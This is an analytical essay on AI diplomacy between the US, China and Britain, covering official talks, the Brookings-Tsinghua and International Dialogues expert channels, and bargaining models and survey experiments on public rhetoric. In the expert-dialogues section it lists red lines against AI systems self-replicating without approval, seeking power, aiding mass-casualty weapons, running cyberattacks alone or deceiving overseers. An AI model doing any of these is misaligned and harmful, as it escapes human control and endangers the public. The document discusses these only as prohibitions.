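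Britain and China describe their relationship differently in public. When Foreign Secretary Yvette Cooper visited Beijing in June 2026, the Chinese government (2026) reported that she wanted deeper cooperation in several fields, including AI. *Foreign Secretary completes landmark trip to China and India*, the British press release carried by Rawat (2026), presented the trip as a way to "bolster UK security". A new British government took office soon afterwards. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told his Chinese counterpart in July that it would keep the partnership, but Xinhua's *Chinese FM urges Britain to avoid imposing security implications* (2026) did not list AI among the areas of cooperation.

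The most specific British proposal came from Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6. In a speech at the Doha Forum in Qatar on 5 December 2026, she called for crisis hotlines, incident reporting and cooperation on safety testing with China. *Why MI6's chief wants to talk to China about AI risks* (Europeans TODAY, 2026) reports that she also said China remained a security challenge. The matter was urgent, she said, because "released models cannot be recalled" (quoted in Constantin's *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*, 2026).

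Metreweli warned about China while also framing it as a partner, and she evidently saw no contradiction. In the official transcript, *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*, she praises the "quiet channels" through which her service engages adversaries. But she announced no agreement or timetable. After at least one round of formal dialogue, Britain was still asking for the kind of line that Washington and Beijing had announced in September.

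Russia and China are closer politically than either is to Britain or France. Russia's foreign ministry reported consultations in Beijing on military AI early in 2024. In their joint statement that May, Presidents Vladimir Putin and Xi agreed to hold regular consultations on AI, coordinate their positions when international bodies discuss its regulation, and support each other's AI conferences. They called each other partners throughout and accused the United States of trying to contain them both. Despite these close ties, the statement covers AI in much less detail than the American-British memorandum does.

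### Friendly words or close interests

The American and British governments agreed on more than any of these pairs, but they also routinely share intelligence, belong to the same military alliance and have related legal systems. Several of the leading American AI companies have offices in London. Bucknall and colleagues warned that joint safety work can expose secrets or help a rival to catch up, and a government worries less about both when the other side is an ally that already sees many of its secrets. Ministers of such close allies naturally speak warmly of each other, so their warmth may result from the same closeness that made joint testing possible.

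France, Britain and Russia all describe China as a partner, but their known AI arrangements with it consist of declarations and conversations. American leaders describe China as a rival, yet they have agreed on an incident channel with it, though the channel is unfinished. Tone alone can't explain this difference. A better explanation is that American and Chinese companies build the most capable models, so each of those governments has more reason to want a warning from the other than from France or Britain.

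The comparison covers a handful of cases, which are included because the governments announced something. Failed attempts at cooperation between friendly countries would be harder to find. The measure of friendliness is also poor. British and Chinese ministers use the phrase "comprehensive strategic partnership", but this is a standard grade in Chinese diplomacy that Beijing applies to dozens of countries, so it is weak evidence of how much either side trusts the other.

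The larger problem is that none of these agreements limits what companies may develop, and hostile language should do the most harm to talks about such limits. The examples of Britain and France show that friendly language doesn't automatically lead to joint testing, but not how it would affect talks about limits, because nobody has tried to negotiate a limit with them.

### Experts who kept meeting

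Official American-Chinese talks on AI lapsed after the Geneva meeting in May 2024. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of the security studies centre at Tsinghua University, called the gap of more than two years remarkable given how fast the technology was moving. Unofficial talks with Brookings, which her centre runs on the Chinese side, continued throughout.

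The Brookings-Tsinghua series began in October 2019. Li, writing in China Focus, counts twelve rounds, with delegations of nearly 40 experts, held through a pandemic, a trade war and two changes of American president. The series' main product is a glossary of AI terms used in national security, with parallel American and Chinese definitions. The organisers published it in August 2024, three months after the Geneva meeting, and updated it in January 2026. Participants have also discussed more than terminology. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, who has taken part for seven years, discusses shared concerns about AI-enabled cyber and biological dangers.

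The International Dialogues on AI Safety are more technical. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit organisation, convenes them, and leading scientists from China and the West have met five times since October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024 they agreed on five "red lines". An AI system should not:

- copy or improve itself without human approval;
- seek undue power;
- help design weapons of mass destruction;
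- carry out serious cyberattacks by itself;
- deceive the people who are supposed to oversee it.

They discussed the problem of deception again in Shanghai in July 2025, with the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao present. Researchers from the Safe AI Forum met scholars at Fudan University in March 2026 to compare the two countries' rules for frontier models.

Li gives three reasons why this research network has lasted: both countries face the same technical risks, no international body like the UN's climate panel exists to assess them, and former colleagues now work at institutions in America, Britain and China. Li also credits private foundations, which pay for the meetings, and universities, which can host them without a decision by either president. American-Chinese cooperation on climate change, by contrast, relied on leaders and their envoys, and it shrank when they withdrew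 support. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, likewise said at the Paris summit that Chinese scientists remained in close communication with foreign colleagues (*Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance*).

These meetings may also have survived because they commit nobody to anything, which gives governments little reason to stop them. Chinese participants presumably need at least the tolerance of their authorities, so the Chinese government may have chosen to keep open a channel that involves little commitment.

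### How much of this reaches officials

Some ideas from the unofficial meetings later appeared in government texts. In September 2024, scientists at the Venice session of the International Dialogues called for international agreements on emergency preparedness, including incident reporting. Two years later, the United States and China announced their incident channel. The Beijing red lines of March 2024 included a demand for human approval, and that November Biden and Xi promised human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

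Neither sequence is good evidence of influence. The United States had adopted the nuclear principle for its own forces in 2022, before the scientists met in Beijing. Incident reporting is familiar from nuclear hotlines and aviation, and people propose it without attending a dialogue. *The Window Before the Workarounds* (China Focus, 2026), by the undergraduate Charlie Andrade, proposes a notification channel for AI in military command systems and cites Cold War hotlines as the model. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 also gave both governments a new reason to want such a channel.

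To establish influence, a historian would want a negotiator's testimony or an early draft with wording from one of the meetings. The closest public evidence concerns a different pair of countries. Digital Watch's *China and France issued joint statement on AI governance* reports that Zeng Yi, a Chinese Academy of Sciences professor who also sat on the UN's advisory body on AI, took part in drafting the French-Chinese declaration. This suggests an expert worked with officials on a text, though the text was a set of principles and he may only have polished the wording.

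Ideas may spread more easily when people move between research, industry and government. Li's example is Jade Leung, who went from the Centre for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford, to OpenAI and later became chief technology officer of the British institute. But Li thinks that American participants in unofficial talks and the analysts who brief Congress on AI strategy mostly belong to separate professional circles. In China the experts are closer to the state, so their government is more likely to listen to them, but foreigners wonder whose views they are expressing. Officials can also influence what experts say, for example by having a friendly professor try out a proposal first.

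Official talks resumed through Bessent and He, the tariff negotiators, which doesn't support the experts' claim either. Li had written that a bilateral framework might not emerge during this administration, but the two presidents announced one in September.

The glossary is perhaps the most revealing case, because a government gives up almost nothing by adopting a definition. Li found no mechanism for feeding the glossary's terms into the work of the US standards agency. The White House and the Chinese foreign ministry used two different names for the technology when they published their September agreement, although more than two years of careful work on shared vocabulary was available to them.

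## What bargaining theory predicts about public statements

Governments that speak warmly of each other usually have similar interests too, so comparing pairs of countries can't isolate the effect of friendly words. A formal model can separate the two in theory, though its results are only as reliable as its assumptions. The modeller fixes what each government wants, lets a leader say something in public, and works out who would then behave differently.

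Four bargaining models apply to public statements, and they differ mainly in whose behaviour a statement changes: the people at home who have to accept a deal, the leader who spoke, the rival government, or negotiators who know voters are watching them.

### A deal has to pass at home

The West German chancellor Helmut Schmidt publicly resisted calls for more government spending until the Bonn economic summit of 1978, where he agreed to a stimulus worth 1% of national output. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, concluded that his reluctance was a pose. Schmidt privately wanted the stimulus but could hardly have got it past his finance ministry, his coalition partners and the central bank, so he "let himself be pushed" by foreigners. Similarly, President Jimmy Carter promised to free domestic oil prices, which his economic officials favoured and Congress had blocked, and during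 the preparations American negotiators occasionally asked their foreign counterparts to press them harder. The governments kept nearly all their promises. Putnam thought that neither the foreign pressure nor the sympathetic minority inside each government would have been enough alone.

Putnam described this kind of bargaining as a *two-level game*. Each leader negotiates with foreigners at one table and with his own side at another, and a sensible move at one table may be foolish at the other. The two negotiators first reach a tentative agreement. Each then takes it home, where the people whose consent he needs can accept or reject it but can't amend it, since any change would reopen the talks abroad. For simplicity, Putnam assumes at first that the negotiators have no preferences of their own and only want a deal that will pass. He calls the set of agreements that would pass on one side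 that side's *win-set*, which is close to a leader's political room. Two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap.

Putnam counts as ratification any decision at home that a deal needs before it can take effect, even if there is no vote. This includes a trade union's decision to cooperate with an austerity programme. In 1930, the Japanese military had a special role in ratifying a naval treaty. The model therefore applies to China, where a leader needs the cooperation of ministries, the army and senior party figures. Under the model, AI companies also have a kind of veto in both countries, because a duty to disclose incidents fails if the companies don't tell their governments about them.

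Suppose that governments A and B are negotiating a duty to report serious AI malfunctions. Its strictness runs from 0, which requires nothing, to 1, which requires a full technical report on every serious malfunction within hours. A's leader can't get anything stricter than 0.6 accepted at home, because A's companies worry about their secrets. B's leader can't get anything below 0.4 accepted, because critics there would call it worthless. Any duty between 0.4 and 0.6 would pass in both countries.

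Suppose that months of rhetoric framing AI as a race persuade A's legislators that disclosure helps the enemy, and A's ceiling drops to 0.5. The two governments can still agree, and the duty will probably be laxer, which suits A. Its negotiator can truthfully say that he would offer more if he could get it approved at home. But if the ceiling drops to 0.35, no agreement would pass in both countries, and the talks fail. Hostile talk at home therefore helps a negotiator only up to a point, and the people doing the talking may not know where that point is. American negotiators deliberately used domestic opposition as leverage in the Panama Canal talks, when the secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty.

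Partner framing should do the reverse. If it raises A's ceiling to 0.7, a deal becomes more likely, but B can push A further.

A's statements can also leave B's leader less room to compromise. According to *A Preference for War* (Trager, 2024), bellicose rhetoric from a foreign leader makes a compromise look imposed, which gives the leader who hears it a political reason to refuse. Legislators who call for victory over a rival may therefore narrow the win-set on both sides.

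A small win-set can also cause problems after an agreement is signed. Putnam distinguishes deliberate cheating from *involuntary defection*, in which a leader can't deliver what he promised. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused to do it. Beijing could similarly believe that an American president sincerely wants a limit on AI training and still doubt that Congress and AI companies would go along. Foreign governments have trouble telling the two kinds of defection apart, especially since a leader who cheats has a strong incentive to blame his legislature.

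Negotiators want to look constrained enough at home to resist demands but strong enough to keep promises. At Bonn, the Americans worked hard to convince the other governments that domestic politics limited what Carter could promise, but that he could deliver whatever he did promise.

A leader known for hostility to a rival might find it easier to win support for a deal, because few voters will suspect him of weakness. But in a later two-level model, *in the shadow of elections* (2023), hawks (politicians with a reputation for taking a hard line) may reject deals that would benefit both countries if voters choose candidates with future bargaining in mind. Presumably this is because voters value a tough bargainer most while there is still something to bargain over. In extreme cases, hawks may accept worse deals than doves would.

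The model explains what happens when a win-set shrinks, but it doesn't show that speeches shrink it. Voters may have views that no speech changes, or leaders may repeat what voters already think. Public statements can also mislead if taken too literally. Anyone who judged the Bonn summit's chances by what Schmidt said in public would have guessed wrong.

### Pledges that are expensive to break

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) introduced the standard model of audience costs, the support that leaders lose by going back on their word. In the model, two leaders confront each other in a crisis, and at every moment each can attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down loses more support the longer the public confrontation has gone on. Leaders who don't want to fight therefore have a reason to back down early, and those who stay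 in are more likely to be willing to fight. Each side thus learns something about the other's willingness to fight that it could not have learned from private assurances.

Fearon writes about threats of war, but the same logic applies to promises of restraint and to refusals, which can block a deal that both sides want.

In the disclosure duty example, both countries would accept a strictness between 0.4 and 0.6. Before the talks, A's leader publicly pledges to accept at most 0.5, and B's leader pledges to get at least 0.55. No number satisfies both pledges, so any deal would require at least one leader to break his. Suppose a deal anywhere in the range is worth 10 to each leader, no deal is worth 0, and breaking a pledge subtracts 4. At 0.55, B's leader keeps his pledge and gets 10. A's leader breaks his and gets 10 − 4 = 6, which is more than the 0 he would get without a deal, so he signs.

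If breaking a pledge lowers a leader's payoff by 12, A's leader would end up with 10 − 12 = −2 by breaking his, so he would walk away. B's leader would do the same if A insisted on 0.5. The talks fail even though both countries would have accepted any duty between 0.4 and 0.6 before the leaders spoke.

Splitting the difference, as a mediator might well suggest, makes things worse because both leaders break their pledges at 0.52. With a penalty of 4, each gets 6, when one of them could have had 10.

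Agreement gives way to deadlock when the penalty for breaking a pledge exceeds 10, the value of the deal. Pledges should therefore block small deals more easily than large ones, which conflicts with the idea that hostile rhetoric mostly endangers ambitious agreements because they need the most trust. A leader might refuse to break a vow for a phone line but break it for a treaty he thought would prevent a catastrophe. However, the penalty could also grow with the size of the deal, since voters who would hardly notice a phone line might be furious about foreign inspectors.

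Leaders make these pledges because a pledge works when only one side makes it. If only A's leader had spoken, and he would lose 12 by breaking his word, he would sign nothing stricter than 0.5, and B's leader would have to accept that or get no agreement. Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar showed in 2005 that when both leaders can make pledges, each does better by making a high public demand, whatever the other does. If both would lose about the same amount by breaking a pledge, the result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which their demands can't both be met and both end up worse off than if neither had been able to pledge anything. If each would lose 4, the pledges in the example reduce the two leaders' combined gains from 20 to at most 16.

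Deadlock is a greater risk when neither leader knows how much breaking a pledge would cost the other. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) summarises an older result by Vincent Crawford: if these costs are private, disagreement is possible, and if high costs are improbable, some risk of disagreement is unavoidable. This is because a negotiator who expects his opponent to back down easily is tempted to make a bold pledge, and sometimes both sides are stuck with pledges that are too costly to break. If each leader independently has a one-in-two chance of facing a cost of 12 instead of 4, both are stuck a quarter of the time.

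In the laboratory experiment reported in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), people were less greedy than the theory predicts. Pairs of players divided 12 euros. One player proposed a split, and if the other refused it, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could first bind herself to refuse anything below an amount she named. A purely selfish responder would have named 10 euros, leaving the proposer with the 2 he could get anyway, but most named about half. In another version, both players could bind themselves at the same time, which is dangerous in theory, yet both stayed even closer to an equal split. By the late rounds these pairs wasted almost no money, while pairs who couldn't bind themselves were still losing money to refused offers.

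So pledges on both sides needn't clash if both sides can see the same fair answer. Twelve euros have an obvious midpoint, but AI agreements often have no equivalent. Equal ceilings on computing power might look fair to the country that is ahead and like permanent inferiority to the country that is behind. If both leaders pledged to accept only what is fair, there could be no ceiling that satisfied both. Unlike political leaders, the players also had no voters to answer to, and their careers didn't depend on looking tough.

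A more damaging objection is that leaders seldom bind themselves in this way. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and reported in 2011 that they found hardly any. Leaders thought it unwise to make threats they couldn't back out of. The public cared more about whether a policy was good than whether it matched an earlier speech, and cared about national honour whether or not anyone had made an explicit threat. Authoritarian governments didn't interpret democratic threats as the theory requires. Audience costs played a secondary role in a few crises, but in those the public had wanted a hard line before the leader said anything. Marc Trachtenberg likewise found little sign of audience costs in his 2012 study of a dozen great-power crises.

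Matthew Baum's *Going Private*, which uses data on American behaviour in all international crises from 1946 to 1994, offers a reason for leaders' caution about speaking publicly. Doing so makes a bad result more politically damaging, and a leader can't be sure how the public will react once it is paying attention. Presidents were less likely to speak out when the national security interests at stake were modest. A leader who follows this pattern would keep quiet about a minor AI agreement until it was ready to sign.

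Vagueness protects a leader nearly as well as silence. Trump's rejection of any "globalist scheme" left him free to approve a two-country warning line, because nobody could show that the line was such a scheme. Race framing is vaguer still. A leader who says "We will win" promises a result but doesn't rule out any particular agreement, and so has little to take back. This model applies mainly to specific refusals and promises, and public statements on AI contain fewer of those than their tone suggests.

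A leader who never faces voters can still make a credible public pledge if senior colleagues are able to act together to punish him for breaking it, and foreign governments can see that they might. Foreign governments would struggle to judge whether Xi's colleagues could or would do this, which makes it hard for him to gain credibility this way even if they would punish him.

### What each government expects of the other

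Audience costs change what the speaker can do, but a statement may also change what the rival expects. *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) is the classic account of why those expectations matter. The *security dilemma* is that the steps one state takes to protect itself tend to make others less secure. They respond, and everyone may end up worse off even though nobody wanted a conflict. Jervis argued that states find it easier to cooperate when being exploited would do them little harm, when exploiting others would gain them little, and when each expects the other to cooperate. It also helps if defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. That last condition is hard to meet with advanced AI, because a model that finds flaws in software can be used both to repair them and to attack with them.

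A small example shows how much expectations can do. Two governments each decide whether to restrain AI development or race. They choose once, at the same time, without seeing what the other has chosen. These are the payoffs to one of them, and the other's are the same:

| | The rival restrains | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Mutual restraint is the best result for both, but a government that holds back alone gets 0. If its rival holds back with probability *p*, a government's average payoff is 4*p* from restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from racing. Restraint is better only if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, so *p* must be above 2/3. A government that thinks its rival is only slightly more likely than not to hold back should therefore still race.

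A public statement affects the choice only if it moves *p* across that threshold. Raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.7 changes the choice from racing to restraint, but raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 does not change the choice, and neither does a hostile speech that lowers it from 0.95 to 0.75. Each government also has to consider what the other expects. An American president could race even if he were sure that Beijing would like mutual restraint, because he thinks Beijing expects him to race and will therefore race too.

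Verification lowers the threshold. If inspectors could detect a racing rival early enough to raise the payoff for restraining alone from 0 to 1, restraint would be the better choice whenever *p* was above 1/2.

If the payoff from racing alone is 5 instead of 3, the expected payoff from racing is 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. Restraint would then be better only if *p* were above 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even a government that is certain of its rival's restraint does better by racing, since it gets 5 instead of 4. No speech about whether the rival can be trusted can change that choice.

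Statements about the technology could still have that effect. "They will cheat" is a claim about *p*, but "whoever wins AI wins everything" is a claim that the payoff from racing alone is 5, or perhaps 50. People who use partner framing often dispute that payoff, because being first is worth much less if a country that races ahead might lose control of its own systems. In this model, race framing and pessimistic claims about negotiability do different kinds of damage, and evidence that the rival keeps its promises would answer only the claims about negotiability.

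#### Why friendly words don't reassure

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and it binds nobody. Suppose an American president calls for shared restraint. If he prefers mutual restraint to racing alone, he wants China to hold back so that he can safely do the same. If he plans to exploit China's restraint, he wants that restraint even more, since his payoff is 5 if he races alone and 2 if both countries race. He would give the same speech in both cases, so Chinese officials can't infer his intentions from it.

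Hostile talk can be more informative than friendly talk, because a government that hopes for restraint abroad has no obvious reason to frighten its rival. The rival could therefore reasonably take a threat to win the race as a bad sign. It might also decide that the speech was meant for voters. If every American candidate promises to beat China, the promise is weak evidence of what any of them would do in office. But a rival that isn't sure which explanation is right should still lower *p* a little, and a friendly speech that is just as easy to make would not raise it again.

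Andrew Kydd, a political scientist who developed the main formal model of reassurance in the 2000s, argued that a government can raise another's trust by making a gesture that a trustworthy government would be willing to make and an exploitative one would not. The gesture has to harm an exploitative government more than a trustworthy one. Spending money isn't enough, because an exploitative government gains more from being believed and so would pay at least as much to look trustworthy.

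Letting foreign inspectors into a large data centre might show whether a government would restrain its own AI development or exploit a rival's restraint. Suppose that both countries are racing, with a payoff of 2 each, and that opening the data centre would convince the rival to restrain. An honest government would lose 1 through exposed secrets but gain 4 from mutual restraint, leaving it with 3, so it would let the inspectors in. An exploiter would get 5 from racing alone but lose 3.5 because the inspectors would find much of what it was hiding. That would leave it with 1.5, less than the 2 it already has, so it would refuse. The rival could then tell the two apart by whether they allowed inspection. In practice, both sides would first have to agree that the data centre was worth inspecting, and a government could open one and hide another.

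In *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983), R. Harrison Wagner argued that the two games behind most such examples, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, are usually inadequate models of conflict between states. In a stag hunt, mutual cooperation is best but cooperating alone is worst. Wagner wanted theorists to study how governments enforce agreements when no authority stands above them. Governments rarely make a single, final choice, because they can watch each other, respond and try again.

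Repetition changes the result even in the discouraging version of the example. Suppose both governments show restraint until one races, and both race from then on. The government that races first gets 5 instead of 4 in that round, then 2 instead of 4 in every later round. A government that cares enough about later rounds won't race first, so what each expects the other to do matters again, and public statements might too. The exception is a lead so large that it ends the contest, leaving no later rounds. Describing AI development as a race usually implies that such a lead is possible. People who disagree about whether speeches can help the talks may really be disagreeing about whether a lead in AI could be decisive.

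### Talks that voters can't watch

In the 1980s, American and Iranian officials negotiated over trading arms for hostages. Both governments seem to have wanted a deal, but the talks collapsed as soon as they became public. Putnam treats this as a deal that failed at home without a vote. The case also suggests an obvious remedy for the effects of public statements on negotiations, which is to negotiate in secret.

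In 2004, David Stasavage modelled the choice between open and closed talks. In his model, voters can't be sure that their negotiator shares their interests, because he may favour an industry or want credit for a deal. If voters can watch him, he can prove his loyalty by refusing to compromise. Even a loyal negotiator then refuses sensible concessions, because making them could look disloyal. As a result, talks break down more often than voters want. In closed talks, voters can't see him refuse, so refusing doesn't prove his loyalty and the negotiators can settle. But closed talks also reduce accountability, because voters find it harder to tell whether their negotiator gave something away for bad reasons.

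Doubts about a negotiator's skill have a similar effect. In *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, the economists John Fingleton and Michael Raith define skill as the ability to judge what the other side wants. A skilled negotiator can safely push hard when he knows that his opponent will give way. If the people they represent can watch the talks, less skilled negotiators will push hard too, to hide that they can't tell whether the opponent will give way. That makes delay or failure more likely, so talks go better overall when outsiders see only the result.

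These models fit AI talks well. Few voters or legislators can judge whether a clause about testing procedures gives away anything important, but they can all see whether an American official was tough on China. Officials are therefore tempted to display toughness.

In Shuhei Kurizaki's 2007 model of threats, both governments have an audience at home. By Fearon's reasoning, a private threat is weak because a leader who drops it loses no public support. Kurizaki pointed out that secrecy also makes it easier for the other side to give in. Suppose Washington demands that Beijing shut down a model that is attacking American banks, and threatens retaliation. Beijing loses 3 if it complies, plus another 4 in humiliation if the public knows about the threat. It loses 10 if it refuses and Washington follows through.

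In this example, Beijing thinks there is an 80% chance of retaliation after a public threat. It expects to lose 8 by refusing and 7 by complying, so it complies. After a private threat, it puts the chance at 40% and expects to lose 4 by refusing and 3 by complying, so it complies again. The private threat is half as believable but works just as well, and nobody has to back down in public. The public threat would do better with other numbers, for instance if backing down in public were barely humiliating. But a demand to admit fault over an AI system seems likely to be humiliating, which is an argument for handling incidents privately.

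A leader might therefore attack a rival in speeches, make concessions to it in private, and benefit from both. Putnam noticed that people tolerate some difference between what a leader says at home and in negotiations, but "in the end either energy prices rise or they don't". In AI talks, two governments can keep the workings of a warning line secret, but they can't secretly stop large companies from training new models, because the companies, their investors and probably a legislature would have to know. Once such a deal became public, every hostile speech that had shrunk the win-set would count against it.

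Secrecy also removes the benefit of a public promise, because a leader who breaks a secret commitment faces no audience cost. The other government may then have only the expectation of future dealings to rely on. One solution is to bargain in private and announce the result in public, so that negotiators can trade concessions without posturing and leaders still have to answer for the final text. This works only if both governments publish the same commitment.

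### What the models predict

A single speech can have several of these effects at once, and they may conflict. An American president who says that China never keeps agreements may get better terms by convincing Beijing that the Senate is hard to please, but he may also convince it that he intends to race China on AI. Testing the theory requires knowing who heard the statement and what they already believed, as well as how hostile it was.

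| Model | Hostile statements | Friendly statements | Little effect if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level game | Fewer deals would pass at home. The speaker gets better terms, until no deal would pass in both countries. | More deals would pass at home. Agreement is more likely, perhaps on worse terms for the speaker. | Voters, officials and companies have already made up their minds |
| Costly pledges | A specific refusal gains leverage if one leader makes it and risks deadlock if both do. | A specific promise of restraint becomes more believable. | The pledge is vague, or voters like the deal enough to forgive a reversal |
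| Expectations about the rival | The rival becomes less willing to restrain if it takes the words seriously and was close to the threshold. | Words alone do almost nothing. A gesture that an exploiter would avoid can reassure. | Racing alone pays more than mutual restraint and there is no next round |
| Secrecy | Negotiators who have an audience copy the hard line. In private talks they can still settle. | Negotiators who have an audience risk looking disloyal or unskilled. In private they risk less. | The talks stay private and the deal needs nobody else's consent |

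## Experiments on how audiences react to threats, concessions and race messages

The bargaining models depend on assumptions about how people react to what leaders say. Fearon's model works only if voters punish a leader who drops a threat. In Putnam's, hostile speeches matter only if they change which deals would pass at home. Researchers can test these assumptions with survey experiments. They write several versions of a short story about a president and a foreign rival, show each respondent one version at random, and ask whether the respondent approves of how the president handled the situation.

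Historical cases don't allow such clean comparisons, because leaders choose which threats to make. A president who expects voters to punish a retreat will avoid threats he might have to drop, which leaves few dropped threats for historians to study. Snyder and Borghard found hardly any audience costs in real crises, but voters might still punish a retreat severely if they saw one.

Unlike negotiators, though, the respondents have no access to intelligence reports, can't bargain, and lose nothing if they misjudge the rival. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer has compared the same experiments on political elites and ordinary citizens, and found that the two groups usually react to the stories in similar ways. The results may therefore be some guide to how legislators react too.

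### Dropping a threat

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence of audience costs. Some of its American respondents read about a president who threatened to use force against an invader and then did nothing, and others read about a president who stayed out from the start. The invader succeeded in both stories, but respondents thought worse of the president who had made the threat. The penalty appeared under a wide range of conditions and was larger when the president escalated further before backing down.

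A penalty for backing down makes a threat believable only if it is bigger than the penalty for carrying the threat out. If a president would lose 10 points of approval by retreating and 15 by fighting, he should retreat, and a rival who knows this can ignore the threat. Trager and Lynn Vavreck pointed out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager 2024, first published in 2011) that Tomz had not compared the two penalties, so they measured approval at every outcome of a crisis, including war, in two large survey experiments.

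Leaders can also lose less support for backing down if they explain why. In a 2012 experiment, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz varied the explanation and found that a president who justified backing down with new information lost less support than one who didn't. *Is There a Trump Effect?* (2019) used a survey experiment to show that both Trump and Barack Obama lost less support when they said that backing down was in America's interest.

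This weakens the idea that hostile statements make it hard for leaders to change position later. New information is easy to find in AI, where the facts change every few months. A president who had ruled out talks with China in the spring of 2026 could have cited the July break-in at Hugging Face as his reason for changing his mind.

Most of these experiments deal with threats, while an AI agreement would consist of promises of restraint. The closest comparison is an experiment in which some presidents promised to stay out of a conflict and then joined it. They lost support, but less than presidents who threatened to intervene and then stayed out. If the same holds for AI, a president's public promise to hold back would bind him somewhat, though less than a public threat would.

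Voters may disapprove of a leader who backs down from a threat because he was inconsistent, or because they think he should never have made the threat. *Decomposing Audience Costs* (Kertzer and Brutger, 2016) separates these two reasons and calls the second a *belligerence cost*. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of people approve of a president who stays out of a conflict, 52% approve of one who threatens to intervene and does so, and 44% approve of one who threatens and backs down. The usual experiment compares the 60 with the 44 and attributes all 16 points to inconsistency. But the president who carried out his threat also lost 8 points, so half of the penalty cannot be due to inconsistency.

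Kertzer and Brutger concluded that the traditional experiments may overestimate how much people care about inconsistency, and that how much support a leader loses for inconsistency or belligerence depends on who the leader's supporters are. Hawkish citizens tend to mind inconsistency, while dovish ones mind belligerence. A president with dovish supporters therefore loses support when he makes a hostile statement about China, and may even please them by retracting it. A president with hawkish supporters loses support only if he retracts the statement.

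### When the rival's leader talks tough

A leader's political freedom to act also depends on what foreigners say. Matthew Gottfried and Trager tested this with a large national sample of American adults, using a real dispute between the United States and Russia over a resource-rich part of the Arctic. They independently varied how aggressively the Russian leader spoke, whether the dispute ended in a settlement or a war, and how much of the territory each country got. Then they asked respondents whether they approved of how the US president handled the dispute.

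Aggressive Russian rhetoric raised approval by 18 percentage points for a president who won a war, and lowered approval of settlements that gave the United States less than half of the territory. The president's own statements and the value of the territory did not change in the story, so the Russian leader's words alone made fighting more rewarding for the president and compromise less so.

Respondents also cared a lot about fairness. Approval was highest when the two countries split the territory equally, and it fell when the president got more than half. It rose more between 30% and 50% of the territory than between nothing and 30%. A president who is offered 30% therefore has a political reason to turn it down and gamble on getting half, because he would lose little approval if he ended up with nothing and gain a great deal if he succeeded.

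For AI, this suggests that aggressive statements from Beijing would most damage deals that look unequal to Americans, and would do less damage to a reciprocal arrangement such as a warning line. The analogy is loose, however, because Gottfried and Trager's 18-point figure measures approval of a successful war, and no AI agreement under discussion is an alternative to war.

### Whether hawks can afford to make concessions

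Richard Nixon had a long record as an anti-communist when he went to China in 1972, and many people think this protected him from accusations of weakness. Mattes and Weeks (2018) tested the idea on a representative sample of 1,200 US citizens in April and May 2017. Respondents read about a fictional President Richards in 2027, when relations with China were very tense and the Arctic was a flashpoint. Some read that Richards was known as a hawk, others as a dove. In half the stories he withdrew troops from the Arctic and cancelled military exercises there, and in the rest he left things as they were.

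Conciliation raised disapproval by 35 percentage points when Richards was a dove, but by only 12 when he was a hawk. Mattes and Weeks then told respondents how China had reacted. If China had taken advantage of the gesture, both kinds of president lost support, but the dove lost more. If China had responded with friendship, the hawk gained support, while the dove still lost some.

In experiments, voters responded better to conciliation from a hawk than from a dove for two reasons. They were more confident that it served the national interest, and they came to see a hawk who made peace as a moderate. *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks, 2019) reported the same advantage for hawks in a series of similar experiments.

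This is the best experimental evidence that Trump's hostile language could help him at home. It is consistent with his actions in the autumn of 2026, when he condemned global rules and approved a channel with Beijing in the same week. The effect would probably be a different size for the AI channel, because Richards gave up troops and exercises without getting anything in return, while the channel is reciprocal and requires neither country to give up a weapon. The experiment also gave Richards a fixed reputation, whereas a real president's opponents would try to change his. Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Ken Schultz argued in 2018 that Trump could not count on a hawk's advantage in his talks with North Korea.

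Leaders have another reason to sound hawkish even if voters would like a deal. Friedman (2022) linked hawkish candidates' electoral advantage to voters seeing them as strong leaders, after accounting for how closely the candidates' positions matched voters' own. Hawkishness did not win votes by making candidates seem decent or compassionate. In an experiment whose analysis he had specified in advance, he then confirmed that hawkish positions cause people to see a leader as stronger. Some race rhetoric may therefore be an attempt to look strong, and a poor guide to which agreements the speaker would sign.

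#### The same reputation abroad

A hawkish reputation helps a leader much less with the other side's public. Two experiments in the spring of 2021, each with more than 2,000 American respondents, reversed the roles by presenting a Russian president who closed one of his Arctic bases and said he hoped to find common ground. The story described him as either a hawk or a dove. Respondents then chose whether the United States should build more bases, keep the same number, or close some in return.

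When the United States was the stronger power in the Arctic, about 30% of respondents wanted to return the hawk's gesture and about 46% the dove's. Respondents were also 31 percentage points more likely to think the dove wanted peace. When Russia was the stronger power, they still found the dove more sincere, but this made almost no difference to what they wanted to do. Fewer than one in five would close an American base in return for either leader's gesture.

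Support for closing American bases rose from 18% to 44% if the stronger Russia made a larger gesture, closing seven of its nine bases instead of one. This is consistent with Kydd's argument about reassurance. But larger gestures did not significantly narrow the gap between hawks and doves, so a hawk couldn't simply make up for his reputation by offering more.

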